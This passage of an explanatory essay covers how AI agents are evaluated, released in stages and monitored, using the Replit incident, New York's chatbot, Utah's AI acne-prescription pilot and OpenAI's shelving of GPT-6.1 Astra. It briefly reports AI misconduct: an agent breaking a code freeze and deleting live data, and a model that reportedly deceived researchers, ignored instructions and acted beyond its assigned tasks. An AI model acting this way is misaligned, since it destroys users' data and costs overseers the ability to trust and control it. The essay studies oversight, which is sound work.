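Replit's response relied heavily on the last column. Its chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if it breaks a freeze after respecting one in 100 test runs.

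New York City's chatbot is the clearest evidence that finding an agent's faults is not enough to get it taken offline. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2 April 2024) reported that the city would keep the chatbot online despite the published errors. City officials added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice and improved some of the answers. The chatbot stayed online for another 22 months. The journalists had done a basic evaluation for free, but the city had no rule requiring it to shut the chatbot down after a bad result.

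Counting incidents doesn't show whether poor evaluation causes damage either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. More importantly, whether 188 is high or low depends on how many agents were running. To learn whether evaluation helps, one would also need to know how many companies had tested their agents, both among those that suffered damage and among those that didn't.

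No published study seems to compare harm between organisations that use graded evaluation and similar ones that don't. Such a study would be hard to do well. Careful companies probably test more and also restrict their agents' access, so any lower incident rate might come from the restrictions. Serious incidents are also rare. If evaluation cut the share of releases with a serious incident from 2% to 1%, a study would need about 2,300 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

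The case for graded evaluation therefore rests mainly on how it could prevent incidents. The tests in the table target faults that really occurred, and some take little effort to run. Those are good reasons to run them, but they are no basis for estimating what share of incidents graded evaluation prevents.

### When evaluation costs more than it saves

Evaluation can also do harm, by delaying a useful agent or making a bad one look safe. For example, the refund shop's agent A appeared to save 60 cents per refund, but it lost 20 cents once the shop counted the errors its clerk missed.

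Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and doesn't yet know which figure is right. A thorough evaluation costs $5,000 and delays the release by two months, which costs another $12,000 if the agent is good. Without the evaluation, a bad agent would lose the shop $24,000 over the year it took anyone to notice. On these figures, the evaluation pays for itself only if the chance that the agent is bad exceeds 47%.

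A two-week pilot that costs $1,000 would forgo only $3,000, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of a loss were above 15%. This assumes that the pilot would reveal the loss as well as the longer evaluation would, which is plausible for average costs but not for rare disasters. A small chance of large payments to impostors could justify the longer evaluation.

The harm from false reassurance is harder to estimate. A judge like the one described earlier, which caught about a fifth of known fault patterns, might report a 2% fault rate when the true rate is 10%. Managers who trusted that figure might then remove the clerk who had been catching the faults the judge missed, and the shop would be worse off than if it had run no evaluation. Even sound results go out of date when the company changes the model, the tools or the policy.

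### Turning scores into a release decision

The shop can avoid some of these problems by setting its conditions before it sees any results, as the EU rules will require for high-risk systems. Each quality needs its own minimum, and severe violations need a limit that works like a gate. For agent A, the results might be:

| Quality | Condition | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Over 90% of policy statements fully accurate | 190 of 200 (95% interval 91–97%) | Yes |
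| Recovery | Over 90% truthful reports after a payment failure | 97 of 100 (92–99%) | Yes |
| Delay | 95% of refunds finished within a day | 95% within 20 hours | Yes |
| Cost | Below the clerk's $3 per refund | $3.20, counting missed errors | No |
| Severe violations | No payment to the wrong person in 300 runs | None | Yes |

The first two conditions apply to the lower end of the interval, so a weak agent is less likely to pass because of a lucky sample. The agent fails on cost, which the shop could lower by reducing the agent's errors or helping the clerk catch more of them. A weighted average over the five rows might have hidden that failure.

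The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. When $n$ runs contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 300 runs, that is 1%, or 100 wrong payments a month at this shop. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a violation. Limiting what the agent may pay without approval would reduce the possible damage much sooner, and the shop could raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

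### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has used a staged release of this kind for medical prescriptions. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The patient fills out a questionnaire and scans her face, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

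- **First 100 patients:** two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
- **Up to 500 patients:** the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
- **After that:** a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

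To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state, so meeting the targets isn't enough to reduce oversight.

The first stage gives limited evidence about either target. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would still reach 95 out of 100 about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 95% would fall short about 38% of the time. After 100 patients without a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could be about 0.6%. These sample sizes are reasonable for acne treatment, which Nolla chose partly because it is low-risk, but they would be far too small for a dangerous drug.

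The agreement rate may also be too high if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own. Neither target measures whether a patient's skin improved.

The final sample can catch common faults quickly but rare ones only slowly. If Nolla issued 400 prescriptions a month and two were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Over six months, the chance would rise to about 72%. Reviewing every reported side effect therefore matters more for rare harms, if patients notice and report them. ABC News reports that patients can message a physician through the app at any time, at no extra cost.

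The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives these promises some legal force. It runs for 12 months from the launch and requires Nolla to follow the testing and oversight methods in Nolla's proposal, which can be changed only with written approval from all parties. The terms patients accept cannot exclude the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, so Nolla can't protect itself with a disclaimer, as New York tried to. The agreement also lets state-vetted auditors receive anonymised data for statistical checks.

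It is too early to say whether the pilot works. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has also added pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. These pilots may need different numbers of patients because their possible harms differ.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests in which the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

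People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without help. A single score that averaged ability and conduct might have ranked it above the model OpenAI was already selling. Greater independence also makes the reported faults more serious, because nobody is watching each step.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had responded differently to another kind of risk. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The company released it with stronger protections against misuse. Such protections are less reassuring when the model itself deceives its testers, who can't be sure that it will behave the same way after release.

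The decision shows that test results can stop the release of a valuable product. How much harm the tests prevented is unknown, because nobody can observe what the shelved model would have done in public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably had to wait weeks for a better model rather than losing one permanently.

### Monitoring after release

Once its agent is live, the refund shop needs a rule for stopping it. Suppose clerks grade 50 random refunds each week, and the agent normally gets 5% wrong. The shop could go back to approving each refund itself whenever the clerks find seven or more errors in the 50. If the error rate stayed at 5%, chance alone would trigger the rule about once in 85 weeks. If the error rate rose to 20%, the rule would catch it in the first week about 90% of the time.

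A rise to 10% is harder to detect, and the rule would take about four weeks on average to flag it. Complaints, repeat requests and unusually expensive runs can give earlier warnings. The shop should also rerun its tests before it changes the model or the refund policy, because the old error rate may not apply after the change.

The rule has to specify who can switch the agent off. A clerk who notices six identical errors on a Monday shouldn't have to wait to stop it until the weekly count is done, or until a manager who wants to report savings from the agent agrees.
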